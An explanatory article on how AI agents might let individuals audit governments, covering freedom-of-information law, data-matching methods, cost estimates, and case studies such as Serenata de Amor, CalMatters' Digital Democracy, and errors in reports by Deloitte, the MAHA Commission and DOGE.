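# How AI agents let individuals audit governments

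## Who audits governments and what has limited them

Auditing a government means checking how its offices spend money, apply rules and reach decisions. States employ professional auditors, but journalists, campaign groups, academics, companies that lost a contract and occasionally private citizens do it too. These outsiders cannot open a ministry's files themselves, so they depend on what the law requires public bodies to disclose. In most democracies they can read published documents, request unpublished ones and comment on government proposals.

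Almost anyone may use these routes, but few people have, because the work is slow and dull. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as search, code, files and email to carry out a task over many steps, and it can do much of that work. Whether the tedium was the real obstacle depends partly on what the law already requires public bodies to do.

### Reading what governments publish

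In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), better known for letting people request records, also sets the basic duty to publish. Each federal agency must print its procedures and generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. If an agency fails to print a rule there, it cannot hold the rule against a person who had no actual notice of it. Agencies must also post online their final decisions in individual cases, their policy statements and the staff manuals that affect the public. They must also post any record they have already released to someone if people have asked for it three or more times or seem likely to ask again. This last duty is a modest form of proactive publication, the release of records before anyone asks for them.

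Each agency must report every year how many requests it received, how many are still waiting, the median number of days it took to handle a request, how many staff worked on them and how much the work cost. It must also release the raw figures in bulk, free of charge.

Other laws cover spending data. The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 put federal grants, contracts and loans on a free searchable website, now USAspending.gov. In the UK, every authority covered by the freedom of information law must keep a publication scheme, which lists the information it routinely releases. Each month, central departments publish their payments above £25,000, and each quarter, English councils publish theirs above £500.

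These duties only require publication. A council can comply by publishing a spreadsheet of several thousand payments in which one supplier appears under four spellings, and nobody has to explain what any of the payments were for.

### Requesting what they do not publish

A freedom of information (FOI) request is a request for records that a public body must answer by law. In the US, any person may file one with a federal agency, as long as it "reasonably describes" the records and follows the agency's published procedure. The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether to comply and give its reasons. It must provide the records "promptly", but the law sets no fixed deadline for doing so. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency doesn't meet the 20-day deadline by merely acknowledging a request. It must also indicate what it will produce and which exemptions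 it will claim.

An agency can take up to ten more working days in "unusual circumstances", such as a search through field offices, a very large set of records or a need to consult another agency. If it needs still more time, it must let the requester narrow the request or agree on a different date. A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and the agency has 20 working days to decide. The requester can then sue in federal court, where the judge considers the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can skip the appeal and sue at once.

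Congress left agencies little room to blame delays on a surge in requests. A court may give an agency extra time in "exceptional circumstances", but a predictable workload of requests does not qualify unless the agency shows reasonable progress on its backlog.

The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, including classified material, trade secrets, internal deliberation, personal privacy and law enforcement files. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency has to release the rest. The Act covers only the federal executive branch, not Congress or the federal courts, and the states have their own public records laws.

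The UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* extends to local public bodies, including councils, schools, police forces and hospitals. A request must be in writing and give a name, an address for correspondence and a description of the information. The authority must confirm whether it holds the information and, if it does, supply it promptly, no later than the twentieth working day after receiving the request, whereas the American deadline is only for deciding on the request. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the Act, the count starts when the organisation receives the request, not when it reaches the right member of staff.

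An authority that is still weighing the public interest in disclosure may take a longer, "reasonable" time, but within the 20 days it must send a notice naming the exemption and estimating when it will decide. Authorities must also advise and assist requesters. They may refuse a request if the estimated cost exceeds a set limit, or if the request is vexatious, meaning that it causes burden or distress out of proportion to its value. A requester who disagrees with a refusal can complain to the regulator and then go to a tribunal.

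Both statutes also cover the format of records, which matters more now that software can read them. An American agency must supply a record in the format the requester asks for if it can readily reproduce it that way. A British authority must, so far as reasonably practicable, provide a dataset in a re-usable electronic form. The law therefore mostly supports a requester who wants a spreadsheet rather than a scanned printout.

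Access to records is much worse in practice than the statutes suggest. Massoglia (2026) writes in *People are requesting more government records than ever* that waits can run to hundreds of days or even years. Massoglia, who edits MuckRock, a US site that helps people file requests, reports that agencies fully granted just 12.1% of the requests they processed in fiscal 2024, when the total topped 1.5 million. The other 88% were not all refusals. They include many partial releases and many cases that agencies closed on technicalities or because they said they had no matching records.

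### Commenting on what they propose

Before a US agency makes a binding rule, it generally has to ask the public for comment. Under Section 553, on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, the agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register with its legal authority and the terms or subject of the proposed rule. It then lets "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments. After considering the relevant submissions, it issues the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The newer text in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023) also requires agencies to post a short summary of the proposed rule on Regulations.gov, the government's website for rulemaking.

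Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, gives a usual range of 30 to 90 days. For a "significant" rule, such as one likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more, the agency must also prepare a cost-benefit analysis, which gives outsiders numbers to check.

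The Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must consider and respond to significant public comments, the written submissions people make on proposed rules. Courts have struck down rules when an agency ignored a serious objection. Comments are not votes, however, so an agency that receives ten thousand copies of the same argument only has to answer it once.

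The duty has large exceptions. Rules about military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and contracts fall outside section 553, and an agency can skip the whole procedure for "good cause" when it finds that asking the public would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies still use the good cause exception, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). In a 2025 memorandum, the White House told agency heads to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the exception allows, reasoning that enforcing an unlawful rule is itself against the public interest. Agencies often invite comments on rules they have issued without the usual procedure, but they do not always reply, according to GAO's page on the subject, also titled *Federal Rulemaking*.

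Britain has no general statute of this kind. Some laws require consultation on particular decisions. English councils, for example, must give people at least 21 days to respond to most planning applications. When a public body does consult, the courts apply common-law rules that require it to ask while the proposal can still change, give enough information for an intelligent answer, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the answers into account. Under the government's consultation principles, which are not legally binding, departments should publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay.

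### What official auditors can do that outsiders cannot

GAO works for Congress, auditing accounts and examining whether federal programmes work, usually because a committee requests it or a statute requires it. Federal law gives GAO a right to agency records, and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. An inspector general works inside a single department or agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general have access to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from contractors and others outside government.

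The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) certifies the accounts of central departments and reports to Parliament on whether they got value for money. The National Audit Act 1983 lets the NAO's head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, demand documents from the body under examination and explanations from the people who hold them. It also bars the office from questioning the merits of policy objectives.

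A private person has almost none of these powers. FOIA's nine exemptions let an agency black out a page for a citizen, but under an express provision of the law they give it no ground for withholding the page from Congress. No outsider can subpoena a contractor's invoices or make an official explain a payment. An AI agent does not change that, because it has the same legal standing as the person who runs it.

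The Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014 lets any interested person, and any journalist, inspect and copy an English council's accounting records, contracts and receipts for 30 working days each year while the accounts are under audit, but few people use this right.

Official auditors lack breadth. GAO and the NAO each choose a limited number of subjects a year, and neither spends its time on one small town's purchases. Outsiders could in principle examine the subjects these offices leave out, since there are many more of them.

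### What it costs an outsider to try

Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulties people face in dealing with government, which help explain why so few individuals audit it. *Administrative Burden* (2018), by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, divides these difficulties into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, fees, evidence and waiting. Psychological costs are the stress, the frustration and the sense of being at an official's mercy.

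Herd and Moynihan wrote mainly about people claiming benefits and trying to vote, but their scheme also fits an FOI request well. A requester has to know that a record exists, which office holds it and what officials call it, or the request will not "reasonably describe" the record. The requester may then have to answer follow-up letters, narrow the request and appeal. Massoglia describes agencies sending requesters "still interested" letters and often closing the case within days if no answer comes. Someone busy with a job and a family can easily miss such an email, and software that monitors an inbox is less likely to.

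### AI agents and Karpathy's claim

In an essay reprinted in the newsletter Fred Talks (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher describes an AI agent as essentially a loop. A program calls a language model, runs whatever tool the model selects, feeds the result back, and repeats until the model determines that the task is finished. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can download a year of procurement notices, write code to match the winning firms against a company register, open the filings that look odd, and draft a request for a missing contract.

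The best-known statement of what this might do for accountability comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), he was working independently by March 2026. On 4 April 2026 he noticed a post on X by Harry Rushworth, who had noted that the British government, with its dozens of departments and hundreds of public bodies, had no organisation chart, and had made one. Karpathy wrote a few paragraphs in response, though he called the link to his own thoughts "half-ish related".

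Karpathy (2026) observed that states have historically made society legible to themselves. The idea comes from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which describes how governments used surnames, land registers and standard measures to make people countable and taxable. Karpathy thinks AI lets society make governments legible in turn. In this view, accountability has been limited by intelligence, meaning the ability to process raw data, combine it with expertise and draw conclusions. Access has not been the constraint, because governments already publish an enormous amount. A 4,000-page spending bill is public, for example, but until now only a few trained professionals, especially investigative journalists, could work through such material.

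Karpathy's examples include detailed accounting of budgets, tracking changes between drafts of a law, comparing legislators' votes with their speeches, and tracing a lobbyist through firm, client, legislator and committee to a vote and then a regulation. He suggests that local government may be the most interesting case, since fewer reporters cover it.

Karpathy's post contains no data, and its argument is much stronger for published records than for unpublished ones. If a lack of intelligence was what limited audits of published records, agents searching old spending files should find real problems that nobody had noticed, at low cost, and the findings should survive checking. But agents can't read a page that an agency has blacked out or has not yet sent. Karpathy counts FOI responses among the documents that too few people could process, but somebody has to obtain them first, and the waits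 that Massoglia describes are a problem of access. Access can also shrink. In *Popular Sovereignty and a Right to Know About the Government*, the law scholar Ardia imagines a president who orders agencies to close their records and an allied Congress that repeals FOIA, to show how far the American public's right to know depends on statutes that a majority can undo.

He also concedes that the same tools "can easily cut the other way", but doesn't say how. One worry is that easily produced requests and comments will overload the offices that have to answer them, and Massoglia already counts AI and automation among the causes of the influx. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn of an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy relative to private actors with far more capable AI.

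## Auditing records that are already public

An audit of published records needs a question narrow enough to answer from the files. A payments file can come close to settling whether a council paid any invoice twice in the last three years, but "Is the council corrupt?" is too broad. Suppose a resident of an English town wants to know whether the council has paid invoices twice, whether it splits contracts to avoid inviting tenders, and whether any suppliers belong to councillors. The relevant records are public: three years of payments above £500, the council's contracts register, the national company register and councillors' declarations of interests. An agent works through these records in stages, as a newsroom's data team would.

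### Collecting the files

The agent searches the council's website, downloads the quarterly spreadsheets and logs the address and date of each download, because a council can replace a file later without telling anyone. Three years should give twelve files, and somebody has to notice if one is missing, since the gap would look like a fall in spending.

Agents already do this stage quickly. *The machine fights back*, a newsletter essay by acroll about Canadians using AI to deal with their government, describes how the writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a simple dashboard that combined data from three federal sources. Within ten minutes, the agent found the sources, worked out how each was structured, downloaded the software it needed, and wrote and tested the code. Its first attempt was a single static image, and the writer had to complain to get one that users could explore.

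Some government websites forbid this kind of collection. acroll quotes the terms of one American site, which ban "data mining, bots, or other data gathering and extraction tools", and says many Canadian sites have similar terms. An agent can often get the files anyway, so the resident has to decide whether to respect the terms and ask the office for the data instead. acroll proposes that every public service post a plain text file telling agents where its data is and how to use it, which a small team could do in a week.

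Auditing anything larger than one council can be hard because it may be unclear which bodies to collect records from. Harry Rushworth's *Machinery of Government* map, the organisation chart that set off Karpathy's post, helps because anyone adding up the spending of the British state first needs a list of its parts. Blockchain.News' *AI Accountability Breakthrough* (2026), an aggregator's write-up of the post, adds that such maps can also help with matching names and tracking changes to public bodies. The map is an aid to auditing, and its documented result is the chart itself.

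### Turning scans and recordings into data

The payments come as spreadsheets, but the contracts register may be a scanned PDF, and some councillors fill in their declarations by hand. Current models can turn an image of a page directly into a table. However, a model may misread £1,100 as £7,100, and the mistake won't be obvious from the table. The agent can catch many of these errors by adding up the extracted rows and comparing the sum with the total printed on the page. If the two disagree, or the page has no total, a person should check the scan. Names are harder to check than amounts because there is no total to compare them with.

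CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government, launched a database called Digital Democracy in spring 2024. It links transcripts of legislative hearings to bills, votes, campaign donations and gifts to legislators. According to CalMatters' *Data Sources & Methodology*, an online service uses AI to transcribe the official video within a few hours. Such software commonly has error rates of 10% or 20%, so contractors correct every transcript. Facial recognition suggests who is speaking, and human editors confirm each identification.

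The human review of the transcripts takes at least two hours for every hour of video. Digital Democracy had processed more than 1,600 hours by its launch, so the corrections must have taken at least 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half for one full-time employee. Speech recognition has improved since then, and a project starting today could probably manage with less review. But the methodology page, which CalMatters revised in 2026, still describes the same process.

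### Matching names across datasets

Entity resolution means deciding which records refer to the same person or organisation. It sounds like clerical work, and it is, but most of the interesting findings depend on it. Take three lines from an invented payments file:

| Payee as printed | Amount | Date | Invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brindle & Hay Paving Ltd | £4,860 | 3 March | 1187 |
| BRINDEL HAY PAVING LIMITED | £4,860 | 17 March | 1187 |
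| Brindle & Hay Paving 2 Ltd | £4,860 | 2 April | 0042 |

The first two lines are for one supplier, whose name a clerk typed in two ways. The third is for a separate company that the same owners registered later. The usual method starts by cleaning the names, which means putting everything in lower case, dropping the punctuation and shortening "limited" to "ltd". That leaves "brindle hay paving ltd", "brindel hay paving ltd" and "brindle hay paving 2 ltd".

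The program then counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another and divides by the length of the longer name. The misspelling differs from the first name by 2 characters out of 22, so the two names are 91% alike. The separate company's name differs by 2 characters out of 24, the digit and a space, so it is 92% alike. Because the wrong match scores higher than the right one, no cut-off on name similarity alone can accept the right match and reject the wrong one. The agent needs more information, such as a company number or an address. It can search the company register, where "Brindel Hay Paving" doesn't exist and "Brindle & Hay Paving 2" has its own number and a later date of registration.

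A council with 3,000 suppliers has about 4.5 million possible pairs of names, too many to look up one at a time. The agent therefore writes code that compares only names sharing a distinctive word or a postcode, and looks up the pairs that remain.

Older software matches names by comparing letters, while language models can also use knowledge of the world. Digital Democracy had to link "ACLU" with "American Civil Liberties Union" while keeping the US Chamber of Commerce separate from the San Luis Obispo Chamber of Commerce. CalMatters uses AI and human review for these decisions. People still sort campaign donors by economic interest, one contributor at a time, into 438 business categories. Even so, the newsroom warns that the database "will always be imprecise" as long as California has no identification system for donors and witnesses. A search for Chevron, for example, is complete only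 if the database has correctly joined dozens of records that separate offices created over several years.

The resident's agent can likewise sort the pairs into matches, non-matches and doubtful cases, but a person should settle any doubtful case that a finding depends on.

### Running the tests

Once the names are matched, each test is a short piece of code. To find duplicate payments, the agent looks for lines with the same supplier, amount and invoice number. It finds the first two paving payments only because the matching stage joined the two spellings of the supplier's name. A duplicate doesn't always mean that money was lost, because the supplier may have refunded the second payment. That refund may appear in a later quarter, or be missing altogether because the file lists only outgoing payments.

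An agent can look for contract splitting, where officials divide a purchase into smaller contracts to avoid inviting tenders. If the council must invite tenders for contracts worth £25,000 or more, the agent can sort contracts by supplier and date and look for clusters just below that limit, such as orders of £24,500, £24,200 and £24,800 to one firm within six weeks, which total £73,500. It can also count contracts across the whole council. If 40 are worth between £24,000 and £25,000 and only 6 between £25,000 and £26,000, officials are probably pricing work to fit under the limit. The count doesn't show which contracts were priced this way, and the three orders might be for repairs to different streets after separate storms.

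To find links between suppliers and officials, the agent compares the directors listed for each supplier in the company register with councillors' names and declared interests. This is the weakest of the tests that use only published data, because different people share names. CalMatters has the same trouble telling whether the "Bob Smith" who testified in 2023 is the one who testified in 2024, even though it has video of both. Britain's company register gives a director's month and year of birth, but a councillor's declaration usually doesn't, so a matching name is only a reason to look further.

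The resident should choose the tests before seeing the results. An agent can try hundreds of them in an afternoon, and some will produce false alarms by chance.

### Tracing each hit and publishing

For every hit, the agent should record the file name, the row or page, the web address and the download date, and save a copy of the source. Doing this from the start takes almost no extra work, whereas adding the details at the end means repeating much of the work. Before a finding is published, a person opens its source page, because models sometimes misread a page or cite one that doesn't exist.

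The next step is to ask the council, because the explanation for a strange payment often lies in something it never published, such as a credit note or an emergency authorisation. The agent can draft the letter, but a person has to judge whether the reply adequately explains the payment, which usually takes some knowledge of how councils buy things. Whoever publishes the findings is legally responsible for accusing a named official or firm.

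Auditors who publish their findings online include links to the official records behind them. Citizens Union's *Making Government Readable*, an article about New York City, calls on the city to do the same by linking every AI-written explanation to its official source document. It cites the city's MyCity chatbot, built to answer questions about city government, as an example of the risk of wrong or misleading answers. An independent auditor can also publish the code and the matched data, so that the council can rerun the tests and point to the line it disputes.

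### What it costs to read a 4,000-page bill

Karpathy's example of a 4,000-page spending bill can be used for a rough cost estimate. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. At about 700 tokens a page, the bill comes to 2.8 million tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2, its top model for general use, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The other figures below, including a wage of $30 an hour, are assumptions.

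| Task | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads the bill once | 2.8 million input tokens | $22.40 |
| Model writes 200 tokens of notes per page | 0.8 million output tokens | $32 |
| Person reads the bill at two minutes a page | 133 hours | $4,000 |
| Person checks 100 flagged passages for ten minutes each, and reads 200 random pages | 23 hours | $700 |

Having the model read the bill once costs at least about $54, while a person would need more than three working weeks. The actual cost could be higher because a bill this long has to go through the model in pieces, and agents often send the same text more than once. Much of a spending bill also consists of instructions to strike words from another law and insert new ones, which the agent can't understand without fetching that law. Even if these factors multiplied the cost by five, to $272, the model would still be far cheaper than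 a human reader.

Checking the agent's work costs much more than having the agent read the records. In the example, the person spends 23 hours and $700 on checking, about thirteen times the model's charge. The person checks random pages as well as flagged passages, because the flagged passages alone can't reveal what the agent missed. The random pages give only limited assurance. If 200 of them turn up no missed problem, the agent could still have missed something on up to 1.5% of all pages, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the sample size). In this example, that is 60 pages.

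Auditing spreadsheets costs much less than auditing prose if the agent writes a script to test the rows instead of reading them. Reading a payments file of 100,000 rows, at perhaps 40 tokens a row, would take 4 million tokens and cost $32. A script that tests the same rows might take 2,000 output tokens to write, which would cost 8 cents. The script then runs free on a laptop and gives the same answer every time.

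These prices are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the measured trend from 2023.

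Prices have fallen mostly because small models can now do what only the best models could do before. The top model's list price falls much less. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the version before it. At the 13-fold rate, today's $54 reading would cost about $4 a year from now. But Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter two years later. At 32% a quarter, the reading would cost about $12.

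Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and the earlier work it cites ranges from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. It also found that the cost of running the benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, presumably because people move to newer models that do more work per question. None of the tests in the Epoch study involves reading legislation, and Roodman and Bye say their numbers are not exact. A reader's comment under their article raises what seems the most relevant objection for auditors, that the price of finished work should fall much more slowly because it includes retries and the human who signs it off (the $700 in the table).

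### Brazil's expense receipts

Low-cost software for checking public spending existed before language-model agents. In 2016, a data scientist, a sociologist and an entrepreneur started Operação Serenata de Amor in Brazil to check the expense claims of members of Congress. The project is named after a Brazilian chocolate, a reference to Sweden's "Toblerone affair", in which a politician bought groceries on an official credit card. The founders raised 131% of their crowdfunding target, enough for three months of development, and later relied on monthly donations of around 10,000 reais.

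Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, reimburses its members for meals, travel, rentals and other expenses from an allowance, and publishes their claims. HackerNoon reports that the Chamber had four administrators for about 1,500 claims a day. That is 375 claims each, or a little over a minute per claim in an eight-hour day. At that pace, it is reasonable to think that some bad claims were getting through even if the administrators were honest.

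According to Serenata de Amor's documentation, the project's software has two main parts. Rosie applies machine-learning classifiers to the claims and lists the suspicious ones. Jarbas is a public website where anyone can browse that list and check each suspicion. Rosie's tests were fairly simple. They looked for things like meals that cost far more than usual for the restaurant, or claims made on the same day in cities too far apart to travel between. Jarbas covers the tracing stage, and because it is public, volunteers could share this work, the dullest part of the job.

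The software checked more than 3 million receipts and flagged about 8,000 as suspicious, or roughly one in 375. In January 2017 the group investigated the flagged cases and sent 629 complaints to the Chamber's ombudsman, questioning the expenses of 216 deputies. In the best-known case, a deputy who had claimed for 13 meals on a single day repaid 727 reais, then a little over $200, after the program exposed the claim.

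This is decent evidence for Karpathy's idea that published data can contain problems nobody has had time to find. A few people with donated money checked every claim, which the Chamber's own staff could hardly have done carefully. It is weaker evidence about serious corruption, because automatic tests find receipts that look odd, and a competent fraudster makes sure theirs look normal.

In December 2025 Brazil's federal police carried out an operation against deputies suspected of using shell companies to divert money from the same allowance through contracts for fictitious or irregular rentals. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), a Supreme Court justice authorised the operation and opened the deputies' bank records, and officers found 430,000 reais in cash at one deputy's official residence. The deputies deny any irregularity. A receipt for a fictitious rental can pass every test on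 price and date. Bank records could show where the money went, but a citizen's agent cannot get them.

### California's missing votes

Digital Democracy's best-known finding is that Democrats in the California Legislature, who hold a large majority, vote "no" less than 1% of the time. CalMatters (2024) found this by reviewing more than a million votes by current members. Legislators often kill a bill by not voting, since a bill without enough "aye" votes fails. CalMatters and CBS News followed one popular bill to the Senate's public safety committee, where the four Democrats opposed it but didn't vote, so it died with no recorded vote against it. Families who had lost relatives to fentanyl and had campaigned for legislation learned from the database how their bills had failed.

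The individual votes were already public. The database counted them, which no one could easily do by hand, and linked dead bills to the legislators who had stayed silent. A party will rarely vote "no" if its leaders settle most outcomes before a vote, or if it amends or drops weak bills early. The count shows how seldom Democrats oppose a bill on the record, but reporters had to find out why.

CalMatters says that the stories prompted legislators to call for change. A follow-up on LAist a year later found that the Legislature's public website still recorded every missed vote as "NVR", for "no vote recorded", whether the legislator was ill, in another committee or avoiding a hard choice. No amount of processing can separate these cases, because the Legislature never published the reasons for the absences. Karpathy's argument depends on governments having already released the data, but here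 the published data left out the important part.

Digital Democracy's AI tool also scans the database for story ideas, which CalMatters shares with media across the state. These "tip sheets" flag unusual voting patterns and possible conflicts of interest, according to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*. Ryan Sabalow, the project's reporter, says there that journalists still need sources and knowledge of "how the sausage got made behind the scenes".

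Small newspapers may gain the most from this. Sabalow spent seven years at one in Northern California, and he told Editor & Publisher that he had cared much less about the state's Democrats in general than about his own two lawmakers. A local paper can now get an automatic alert whenever its legislators speak or vote on an issue, which is close to Karpathy's hope for places with few reporters. CalMatters built the system so the paper didn't have to, which took software, contractors and a year of work before the launch.

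### Individuals and small groups in 2026

The most direct support for Karpathy would be a case where one person uses an agent to find misspent money and publishes the evidence, and the government office then acts on it. The small projects with a documented method do less than this. Most make records easier to read but don't test them for wrongdoing.

In New York, Citizens Union describes residents "vibecoding" their own interfaces to city data, meaning they describe the software they want and AI writes it. Reynaldo Muñiz built *What's Happening on My Block?*, which gathers scattered city data into a short brief about one neighbourhood, and he is considering a version that would answer questions in plain language. Another tool, Smith & Moses, lets people follow the state legislature without reading every bill. These tools cover the collecting and reading stages of an audit, but a resident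 who learns that a project has stalled still has to find out why.

Civilytics, a small American consultancy that analyses public finance, comes closer to auditing. It spent part of the summer of 2026 reviewing budgets for grassroots groups in California and Texas, according to its *A summer of budget reviews, and a New York City partnership* (2026). It also used AI to compile data for the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, and turned 56 years of state and local government finance data into a form that people can query. The finance data is useful to outsiders examining a single town, because a budget line is hard to interpret without comparing it with other years and similar towns.

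The consultancy uses language models on its own machines and in the cloud. It reports that the tools help in some places and get in the way in others, and calls the experience "bumpy but educational". Its staff are specialists who already know how public budgets are structured, so their results are weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do with the same software.

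## Errors in automated audits and advocacy research

Civilytics' staff know public budgets well enough to notice when the software hinders them. A newcomer may not, because a language model writes a wrong finding as fluently as a right one and can attach a reference to either. The best-documented mistakes come from professors, consultants and government departments, whose work journalists examine much more closely than a resident's blog. All of them were doing parts of an auditor's job, such as reading contracts or collecting evidence about public bodies. Some certainly used AI, while others made the same kind of mistake without it or have never said how they made it.

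### Invented sources

In 2023 James Guthrie, an emeritus professor of accounting at Macquarie University in Sydney, used Google's Bard chatbot to research a submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry into the big consulting firms. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported that Guthrie and three co-authors wrongly accused Deloitte of a part in a "NAB financial planning scandal" and KPMG of a part in wage theft at 7-Eleven, over which they said several KPMG partners had resigned.

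The submission also claimed that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed construction company, were suing Deloitte. Deloitte's lawyer replied that the firm had been Probuild's administrator and that nobody was suing it over that work. This sort of error is harder to catch than a pure invention, because anyone who searched for the two names together would have found a real connection and might have stopped there.

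Two years later, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released his "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission's report on childhood illness, which cited more than 500 sources. *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom NOTUS, found that seven of them did not appear to exist. The reporters looked up the journal issues and contacted the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety listed under her name.

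It is unconfirmed whether AI produced the MAHA references. The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and declined to comment on AI. In *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) counts four invented titles, not seven, and treats the other three as misdescribed papers. Tuquero also cites a Washington Post finding that some of the links contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence that AI was used.

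Deloitte's case is the closest to an audit. The Australian government paid the firm A$440,000 to review the IT systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients and report on whether the government was obeying the law. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the 237-page report, including an invented quotation from a federal judge (Associated Press, 2025).

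The first error Rudge noticed was a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, which she had not written. The reference looked thorough. A journalist quoted it in an enquiry to the department, DEWR, as a 2021 Federation Press title with the page range 47–9.

In its corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service, but it has not said whether AI caused the errors. The firm repaid the last instalment of its fee, and the department kept the recommendations. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

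*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case in a Canadian province. The World Bank removed a report to review its nonexistent references, according to *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references* (Retraction Watch, 2025). Private requesters also send agencies AI-written appeals that rely on nonexistent court cases.

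*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, reports that one count found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, or about 5%. Journalists found at least six fabricated citations among the 67 in South Africa's draft AI policy, or 9%, and the government withdrew the draft. Seven missing sources among the MAHA report's 500 would be a little over 1%. These figures are poor estimates of how often a model invents a reference, because they include only errors that got past whatever checking the staff did, and some of the European errors may have been ordinary slips. A reader who checks ten footnotes and finds no errors has still learned very little, since at the South African rate that would happen about four times in ten.

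An agent with a search tool can look up every reference it gives, so invented references are the easiest of these errors to prevent. Misdescribed sources are harder. The MAHA report cited a review as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that it had not covered psychotherapy. A study the report cited on children's sleep had used college students. Both papers exist, so a program that checks only whether a source is real would miss these errors.

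### Misread and non-comparable data

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump had created that January and Elon Musk was running. Within two days he had written a program to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for military veterans. The program gave the text of each contract to a language model, which extracted details such as the price and judged whether the VA could cancel the contract. Lavingia called the cancellable ones "munchable".

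Reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts. The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It had used outdated versions of some contracts and extracted irrelevant numbers from others. Sorting the list by price would have exposed the error, because a thousand unrelated contracts would not all have the same price. The program did not need to extract prices, since USAspending already listed them.

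DOGE's public list of savings, the "Wall of Receipts", contained equally large errors that people seem to have made. In February 2025 it listed $8 billion in savings from cancelling a contract worth $8 million. CBS News' *DOGE team's "wall of receipts" shows errors in tallying billions in savings* traced the figure to a mistake in government records, which officials had corrected on 22 January. The contractor had already received $3.8 million, so the government could save at most about $4.2 million. Fixing this one entry halved the savings that the receipts supported.

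DOGE also misunderstood some figures. The government often signs contracts that set only a spending ceiling, then orders work as needed. DOGE counted the unused part of the ceiling as money saved, which is like cancelling a credit card with a $20,000 limit and claiming to have saved $20,000. It counted one $655 million ceiling three times, adding nearly $2 billion to its total. The government had spent only about $400 million under that arrangement in four years. Experts told CBS News that the team had probably misunderstood how such contracts work. When DOGE was later claiming $52.2 billion from cancelled contracts, CBS News reported that Nat Malkus of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, estimated the real effect at about $17.8 billion.

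Even a real cut in a contract's value may save nothing. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) describes an Air Force contract for modernising financial management on which DOGE claimed more than $28 million in savings. The Air Force did cut the contract by that much, but it then extended the contract by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to finish the same work. An agent that calculates savings by subtracting one column from another would repeat DOGE's mistake across the database unless someone had told it what the columns mean and to look for follow-on contracts.

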